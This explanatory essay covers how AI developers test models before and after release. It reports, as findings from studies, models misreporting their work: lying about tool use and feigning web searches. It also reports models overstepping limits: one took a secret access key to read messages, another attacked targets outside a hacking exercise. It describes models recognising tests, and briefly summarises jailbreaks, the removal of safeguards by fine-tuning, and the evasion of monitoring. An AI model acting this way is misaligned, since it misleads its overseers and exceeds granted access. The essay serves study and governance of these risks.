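The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution takes one of three shapes, and for one of them, the Gumbel, these points fall roughly on a line. In terms of the probabilities themselves, the line means that whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor. In this invented example, the exponent halves each time:

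| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | forecast |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would probably see no failures, because even the worst of those prompts causes a failure only once in 10,000 tries. But the forecast is that a set of 100,000 prompts will include one that causes a failure once in ten tries.

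To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking for instructions. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores follow a bell curve. Underestimates matter most because they would falsely reassure a developer.

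The method's predictions were still off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, although the probabilities involved were mostly tiny. Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, but a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment that checked whole answers for a key ingredient, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

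In another experiment, closer to downstream use, they generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a firm uses to turn a general model into, say, a sales or medical assistant. They then forecast how likely the model would be, under the worst of these prompts, to choose a harmful option, such as gaining power, in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a developer can estimate from a small sample of possible products how badly the model might behave in a much larger number, if the sample resembles the products that firms later build.

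All of Jones and colleagues' forecasts depend on the test prompts and the later prompts coming from the same distribution. They ensured this by splitting a single pool of prompts in two, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. A line fitted to prompts from English-speaking doctors would not give a hospital a reliable forecast for patients who speak through an interpreter.

### Tests that do not resemble use

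The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's test results before release and its behaviour in the real world. It gives three reasons for the gap. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, for example because a model can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. Good benchmark scores also do not reliably predict how a model will behave with real users. And nobody can design tests for every way a model might fail. In one study the report cites, people could get past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

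Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of models fine-tuned to sound warm, which they take to imply that some harms surface only in deployment. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The researchers found these errors with their own tests, so the study doesn't quite support that conclusion, but it does show that a firm could make its model less reliable and see no sign of it in the standard scores.

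The review also cites a study of real medical use, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 interactions. The review does not report how many, so the example is evidence that the gap exists but not of its size.

Broader testing before release would catch some of these failures. For example, OpenAI could have tested its GPT-4o update for sycophancy. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends testing throughout a system's life and choosing different tests for upstream and downstream companies. But testers still have to guess what to test for. OpenAI has tried to reduce this guesswork by testing with real conversations.

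### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which they developed at OpenAI:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
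3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers tried this on four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment or encouraging a delusion, and nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

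The simplest prediction is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI usually compares models on challenging prompts, which made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

These percentages are 12 and 7 of 13 cases. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were about extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to the test prompts, so the method predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7, a difference that depends on very few cases. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

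Predicting the rate of misbehavior is harder. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 worked about as well. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, with no significant overall advantage (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less, and a developer does not know in advance which categories will change that much.

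The table shows six categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

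The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the predicted rate was about 21 times too low.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation's software. The software accounted for most of the large errors. Without the errors it caused, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI sees this as an engineering problem it can largely fix. It would be much harder to fix for a hospital's assistant, because OpenAI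 would have to reproduce another company's software and patient records.

The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 just before its release in March 2026, and these were not significantly better than forecasts based on last time's rates or on the challenging prompts. The results above come from a version of the simulation that they improved after the release but before looking at the real rates. They later corrected errors in the comparison figures, which made the simulation look slightly worse.

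The automated search for unlisted misbehaviour has succeeded once so far. It found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, when the team simulated that release retrospectively. Finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence about how many others the search would miss. OpenAI also says that the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so testers still need to deliberately try to provoke rare failures.

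### The conversations that OpenAI left out

For risks that appear downstream, the choice of conversations matters more than any of these errors. The main study used only ordinary ChatGPT conversations, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded conversations with attached files and all use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, and OpenAI's coding product, Codex. A medical firm that builds an assistant on a hosted model would normally use the API, and a bank might give its staff the Enterprise version. The study therefore left out much of the downstream use of OpenAI's models, and its forecasts may not apply to that use. The developer of an open-weight model would usually have no downstream conversations to replay.

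Williams and colleagues ran a separate test on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to predict, so they had another model imitate the responses of files, websites and other tools. At first, a judge shown a real and an imitated continuation mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model was given the original conversation, the code and examples of earlier tool responses.

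OpenAI later used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. In one Astra run, the user had asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages. OpenAI cautions that these results reflect its own internal use more than customers' use, which differs.

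Outsiders can use the method with public data, but less accurately. With 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. This suggests that a hospital's own recent consultations are the best data for predicting how its assistant will behave. The medical firm might be able to replay those consultations before it switches to a new base model, if its contract and privacy law allow, but the base model's developer could not.

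### When a model recognises a test

Realistic prompts also make a model less likely to detect that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to detect tests "evaluation awareness". It matters because a model with this ability might follow the rules during a test and break them elsewhere.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the measure used for the sepsis models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored highest in its family.

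Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how often models recognise tests unprompted. A model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own, and one that can may never consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Standard tests are often very easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether runs were tests, it classed at least 98.9% of runs in every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-like questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

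Researchers can also read a model's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, to see whether it mentions being tested. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra mentioned this in 41.1% of runs at the second-highest level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo also had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about whether Astra is safe. The same caution applies to the 20,000 clean runs described earlier, because the rule of three limits only how often the model fails under test conditions, whatever the reason for its good behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

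Anthropic has seen the same trend as OpenAI. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It also found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes recognised a test without saying so, so counting mentions underestimates how often models recognise tests.

Replaying real tasks reduces the problem but may not remove it. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognised the tests, although the check could not exclude tasks where a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

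### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that notices a test may not behave differently because of it, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment on how far models' own values bias their answers. Starting each prompt with a sentence that called it a test of the model's behaviour greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. Because the researchers added the sentence themselves, they can be fairly sure that it caused the change. But the clues in an ordinary test are much weaker than a direct announcement, so they may have a smaller effect.

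*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites mixed results on whether thoughts about being tested change a model's behaviour. Schoen and colleagues found that inserting or removing such thoughts changed how often a model took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues found small effects at most when they did the same to open-weight reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, in open models, the ability to detect a test was only weakly linked to a change in behaviour, though it examined that link in depth in just one model.

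A developer can't assume that a test is worthless just because the model recognised it. It is safer to measure how much recognising the test changes the model's behaviour, for example by running the same task with and without the obvious clues that it is a test. So far, the evidence that models behave better when they notice a test is weaker for open-weight models, which downstream firms modify most freely, than for the leading closed models.

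Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the network might be fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nobody could be harmed, the 60 runs are weak evidence about what it would do on a real network. The institute does not yet know whether that is the explanation.

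### When the tested model is not the one in use

Even a large, realistic test that no model could recognise would apply only to the version tested. Apollo examined a near-final version of Astra rather than the one OpenAI released. Those two were probably very similar, but a derivative can differ greatly from the model its original developer tested.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes publishing a standard document with each model. The document would state that the safety results apply to one release and one checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and do not automatically carry over to derivatives. Anyone who fine-tunes the model would have to add new results.

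Two recent papers measured how much the results can change. *SafeGene* (2026) fine-tuned models from five families on ordinary tasks and found that the average success rate of attacks on their safety training rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. *NeST* (2026) compared 10 derivatives with their base models and found that the average rose from 44.5% to 53.8%. Both papers promote a method for repairing such damage, so the researchers may have chosen cases with damage to repair. The averages may also hide large differences, since the damage in Guo and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on the fine-tuning method.

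By the rule of three, a base model that passes 1,000 trials probably has a failure rate below 0.3%. The rule gives no limit for a derivative that nobody has tested. Running 1,000 trials on each of the 146 recorded derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 would take 146,000 trials, and IBM would not know about any derivative whose maker kept it private.

Downstream firms can rerun the original developer's tests, but the results may mislead them. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges do not grade reliably. A medical firm's model could get a good safety score because fine-tuning had made its answers to those prompts incoherent. The paper also found that changing the benchmark or the judge could change the conclusion about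 whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe. To learn what its fine-tuning did, a firm should therefore give the original model and its own version the same prompts, and read some of the answers.

### Derivatives and uses that do not exist yet

Every method described so far needs something to sample. The rule of three needs trials of the model in question, the forecasts of rare behaviour need prompts like those that users will send, and the simulation needs old conversations. A developer releasing a base model has none of these for a clinical version that nobody has trained yet. Even if it ran a billion trials of the base model instead of 1,000, it would learn nothing certain about the clinical version.

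A developer can still test particular conditions, for example by training a copy of its model on terse medical notes and checking whether the copy starts to leave out allergies. Such a test can show that a failure is possible, and perhaps how much fine-tuning it takes, but not how many firms will train on such notes or what else their notes will contain.

Jones and colleagues and Williams and colleagues both warn that users may put a more capable model to new uses, which would make past prompts a poor guide to future ones. For example, a hospital might avoid using its old assistant in consultations that involve an interpreter because the assistant handles them badly. If the new model seems good enough, the hospital may start using it there, and the developer's collection of old conversations would contain no examples of that use.

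## What the original developer can do before release

The developer of a base model cannot test a clinical assistant that a medical firm has yet to build from it, but the developer's decisions before release still affect that assistant. If the developer leaves a dangerous subject out of the training data, every model derived from the base model starts without that knowledge, even if the firm doesn't know about the decision. A warning in the documentation helps only if the firm reads it and acts on it.

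### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, to see whether a model that never reads about a dangerous subject stays ignorant of it. They chose biology that is relevant to weapons, and built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms taken from 24,453 texts on the subject. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in.
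2. A small classifier reads the remaining 8% and removes the documents it judges to be dangerous.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed the whole 8%. A milder version used both stages for the last part of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

The filtered models did no worse on tests unrelated to biology. On questions about weapons-related biology, they scored no better than chance when they saw the possible answers one at a time and so could not compare them. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for 10,000 steps (updates to the weights), more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the original training.

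O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models further on encyclopedia articles, a test that matters more for a firm that means no harm. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, another safeguard, which trains a model to scramble its internal states on dangerous subjects.

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer, so the protection weakens if a later firm connects the model to a search tool. They point out that a person with the same tool could find the information without the model. Circuit breaking helped protect against this use of supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood every attack they tried.

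*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes what the 10,000 steps mean. It reports that an unfiltered model shows similar resistance if someone merely changes the form in which its weights express the same behaviour. A toy example shows how this is possible. Suppose a model's output is *s* × *w*, where *s* is fixed and training changes only *w*:

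| | *s* | *w* | Output | Change in output per step, relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 0.01 |

A training step changes *w* in proportion to *s*, and the output then changes by *s* times that amount, so the effect of each step is proportional to *s*². Model B needs about 100 times as many steps as model A to learn the same thing, even though the two behaved identically at the start. Slow learning is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is missing. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance to retraining. This criticism does not affect the finding that the filtered models knew less to begin with.

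Commercial developers have had less success. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. This was a much milder measure than removing nearly all text on the subject, and Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction.

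In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
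| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new model would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth. They probably didn't remove more because attacking software draws on many of the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot wanted a model that was good at programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem how well filtering can limit a dangerous ability that is closely tied to a useful one.

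They also conclude that filtering works better for removing knowledge of whole fields of science than for preventing tendencies, such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. This limits its value against risks that appear late, because some of these risks, such as a medical model leaving out allergies or agreeing with a mistaken patient, do not come from knowledge that filtering could remove.

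Filtering can also make a model less useful to honest users. A filter that removes every document with two suspicious terms also removes harmless biology, and a hospital's infection specialists may need some of the removed material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing single words or passages, since unwanted text often sits inside otherwise useful documents. With hosted access, a provider could also keep the sensitive material in a separate library and open it only to trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. A developer of open weights can't do this, because it can't control who uses the library.

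### Making safeguards harder to train away

Filtering training data does not teach a model to refuse, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so researchers have looked for safety training that lasts. Some methods simulate later fine-tuning during safety training and adjust the weights so that the model still refuses afterward. Others, like circuit breaking, are meant to disrupt how the model processes dangerous subjects.

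In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B to which other teams had added such defences. They modified each model in nine ways, some of them harmless in intent, and tried 40 settings for each. They counted only results where the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a knowledge test, because a model that has lost its abilities is less dangerous even if it never refuses. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help). For every model, the worst result was above 0.74.

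Given these results, a developer of open weights can't rely on any of the tested defences against someone determined to remove them. The results are the worst cases from a deliberate search, so a medical firm might do less damage by accident.

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams test these defences, the best ones last several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. Casper and colleagues also accept that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it take a lot of resources.

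A newer idea is to make a model bad at learning one chosen skill after release. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a released model can stay useful while resisting learning that skill, even when the new training data looks clean. If such a method blocked too much learning, it would also hinder the medical firm, which needs the model to learn from clinical notes.

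### Testing the worst copy someone could make

A developer can't guarantee that its safeguards will last, but it can test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues played the part of a skilled group with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, able to train an existing model further but not to build one like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained one copy to stop refusing requests and others to do as well as possible in biology or hacking.

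They compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3 and the best open-weight models already available. OpenAI had judged o3, a hosted model, to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They included open-weight models because a release adds less risk if people can download something equally capable elsewhere.

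The copies almost never refused and kept their general abilities. In biology, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and no model could get through any simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a small amount of biological risk, and OpenAI took this into account when it decided to publish the weights.

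The study could have underestimated the risk, because the training sets were small, the scaffolds were simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But the comparison with rival open models probably made gpt-oss look riskier than it was, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same extra training.

The comparison with rivals has a different problem, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores two points higher than the last, each can say it added little, but together they have raised the score by 20 points. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as the "High" level.

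Few developers test modified copies at all. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most-downloaded language model from each of ten organisations in 2025, and counted how many mentioned each kind of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Reports that mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training that resists later modification | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of modified copies | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
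| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace derivatives | 0 of 10 |

Some of these developers may have taken measures they did not report. But a medical firm choosing among the ten models would have found only one report that described how a model behaves after someone tries to make it dangerous, and that report covered biology and hacking rather than clinical notes.

### Leaving a margin for later gains

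A developer can test modified copies of a model only with the methods that exist at the time. People will keep using open weights for years, with tools and training methods that nobody has invented yet. The developer can allow for this by releasing only models whose capabilities are well below the level it considers dangerous.

The compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as extra training, gives a rough way to size the margin. Suppose that models of a certain family become dangerous at *D* = 10²⁶ training operations. Known methods already make a released model perform as if it had *G* = 5 times as much training, and new methods double this each year. If the developer wants the model to stay below the dangerous level for *y* years, it can train with at most

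*D* / (*G* × 2^*y*)

| How long the margin must last | Most training the developer can use |
|---|---|
| 3 months (hosted, then tested again) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 year | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 years (open weights) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any steady rate of improvement. A provider that can retest its model every three months and withdraw it needs a much smaller margin than a developer whose copies stay in circulation. In this example, the open-weight model can have only about a seventh as much training, so the hospital would get a noticeably less capable assistant.

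Nobody knows *D* or the rate of improvement precisely, and gains can arrive suddenly, as they did when OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. But developers can measure parts of the margin. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. This suggests that software that simply retries would not quickly make the model an expert, although a well-funded group working offline could afford that many attempts.

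### Controlling who gets the model

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers at first and publish them later if nothing goes wrong. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3. According to NIST, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since published the weights. The staged release gave outsiders time to find a weakness, but Moonshot could still publish the weights before anyone had fixed it.

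The length of the stage also matters. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Twelve days may be enough to notice that a model flatters its users, but it is too short for a medical firm to fine-tune the model, build an assistant and find out that the assistant forgets patients' allergies.

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The provider can then screen the training examples, mix in safety examples, or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues note that mixing in safety examples and repairing the model require control over the fine-tuning, so a developer who releases the weights can't enforce either.

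Screening customers' fine-tuning examples is not enough, because harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals, and people can disguise harmful ones. A provider would learn more by testing each fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. It would still need the customer's help to find faults specific to the product. For example, a general safety test would not reveal that a medical model omits patients' allergies. To check for this, the provider would have to see clinical notes, which privacy law may not allow.

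Screening fine-tuning jobs also conflicts with staged release. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer planning to publish a model's weights may prefer not to block suspicious jobs during the trial period, because it wants to see what people will do with the model once nobody can stop them.

Providers can also check who their customers are. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes stricter identity checks for more capable models. Anyone could download small teaching models anonymously. Researchers and businesses would have to register for stronger ones. Only approved organisations could use the most capable models, through a hosted service that keeps records and can cut off their access. Each model would be given a tier for its capability, how independently it acts, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record, and the highest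 of these four tiers would apply.

This proposal is untested, and it would burden many people who mean no harm. Toh and Jain themselves list the benefits of open weights: private use on a hospital's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, independent audits, reproducible research, and less dependence on a few companies. They also cite a 2024 report by the NTIA, a US government agency, which found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights.

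Restrictions on use are especially likely to hinder defensive research. A security team checking whether a hospital's software is safe may need a model that can attack it, and a rule against hacking blocks the team as well as criminals. Casper and colleagues complain that some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect researchers who test their safeguards in good faith, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

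Access controls also give the upstream provider power over its customers. It could use them to cut off a competitor as well as a dangerous user, or change its terms after a hospital has come to depend on the model. Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and oversee access to them. That would limit the provider's discretion over who qualifies, but a hospital would still depend on the provider to keep the service running.

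### Telling the next developer what it needs to know

Once the medical firm has the weights, the original developer can still influence the firm through documentation and licence terms. Useful documentation would describe the training data, the languages and document types the developer tested, the faults it found, and the uses it did not test. If the developer never tested the model on consultations with an interpreter, the firm would then know that it has to do so itself.

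A licence can turn some of this advice into conditions, for example by forbidding medical use without a doctor's review. Moonshot published K3's weights with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. But a licence does not physically prevent breaches, so the developer has to discover them and be willing to act on them. People also often change or drop the terms when they pass derivatives on.

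*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers do about safety when they build software on other organisations' models. It draws on interviews with 18 of these developers, a survey of 86 more, and 874 reported incidents from a public database, sorted by type of failure.

In the survey, 96% of developers rated checking the original training data as very or extremely important. In the interviews, though, only three of the 18 developers described examining datasets, and five described reading up on the model's risks. Eight said they relied on the companies that supply models to follow good safety practice. Fourteen tested their models for safety, but some only tried a few random questions. The interviewers asked open questions, so some developers may have done more than they mentioned.

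Developers' priorities also differed from what goes wrong in public:

| Concern | Importance to developers (out of 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Content of fine-tuning data | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Leaks of private data | 4.55 | 2% |
| Content of original training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable model | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful or biased output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
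| Unintended use or over-reliance | 4.21 | 30.9% |

An incident could count under several headings, and the differences in importance are small. The database mostly records what users can see, so its entries would rarely identify training data as the cause of a failure, even when it was. It also covers all kinds of AI, including self-driving cars, not only products built on another firm's model. Even so, the low score for unintended use is a reason for upstream developers to state clearly what they have and have not tested. Nearly a third of incidents involved people using a system outside its purpose or trusting it too much.

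Upstream developers are partly to blame for the lack of checking. Survey respondents rated poor documentation as one of their two biggest difficulties, at 4.26 out of 5. One interviewee said the published test results often had little to do with the project. Another described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility, which suggests that a longer list of warnings could protect the firm that writes it more than the product's users.

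The other difficulty with a score of 4.26 was a shortage of staff, and one interviewee's team had no safety specialist. A small medical firm in that position may not read a hundred pages about its base model, and would get more from a ready-made set of tests published with the base model's own results. Those tests could show whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals, but the firm would have to write the test for missing allergies itself.

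## What the original developer learns after release, and whether a model can be corrected or withdrawn

Suppose a pharmacist at the hospital sees that a patient's note leaves out a penicillin allergy. The developer of the base model can only deal with the cause if several people act first:

1. Someone at the hospital notices the omission.
2. Someone realises that the assistant made the mistake, and that the doctor only signed it.
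3. Someone works out that the language model dropped the allergy, rather than the speech recogniser or the software that looks up patient records.
4. Someone reports this to the model's developer.
5. The developer reproduces the fault.

### Where the news gets lost

The pharmacist may correct the note without reporting the error. Even if the pharmacist reports it, the omission looks like any other clerical error if the hospital's incident form has no box for AI. The medical firm usually has to trace the omission to the language model, because only the firm has both the fine-tuned weights and the scaffold. Once it finds the cause, the firm can often fix its product by changing the instructions or the training notes. It then has little reason to contact a developer whose weights it downloaded for free.

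The fault is also hard to reproduce. Privacy law may keep the recording inside the hospital, and even with the recording, the fault may not reappear because the model's output is partly random. If the model omits the allergy in one run out of 50, ten attempts have only an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of showing the fault. A 95% chance takes about 150 attempts. A developer that stops after a few could wrongly close the case.

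These losses multiply. With invented but not especially gloomy figures, 1,000 omissions shrink like this:

| Step | Share that gets through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 30% | 300 |
| Linked to the assistant | 50% | 150 |
| Traced to the model | 20% | 30 |
| Reported to the developer | 20% | 6 |
| Reproduced | 50% | 3 |

The developer receives three cases and can't work out that there were originally 1,000, because nobody knows the real share of cases that gets through each step. Doubling any one of these shares doubles the number of cases that reach the developer, so a form that records which model and version wrote each note might help as much as doubling the number of watchful pharmacists.

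People can also disagree about whether a system's behaviour is a fault. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score implied about the same chance of reoffending in each racial group. Both sides were using the same data, so a developer that can reproduce a complaint exactly may still reject it.

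A report of a fault takes a much shorter route to the original developer when the person who finds the fault was looking for it. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon were stress-testing Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released, and found a way past its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Unlike the pharmacist, the researchers knew which model they were using and had a record of how they had got past the safeguards.

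### What the developer can see for itself

A developer that can watch its model in use doesn't have to wait for reports. How much it can watch depends on how people get the model.

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | Can it change the model in use? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Conversations and ratings, within users' privacy settings | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Hosted access | Requests and answers, but not what the customer's product does with them | Yes, but this may break the product |
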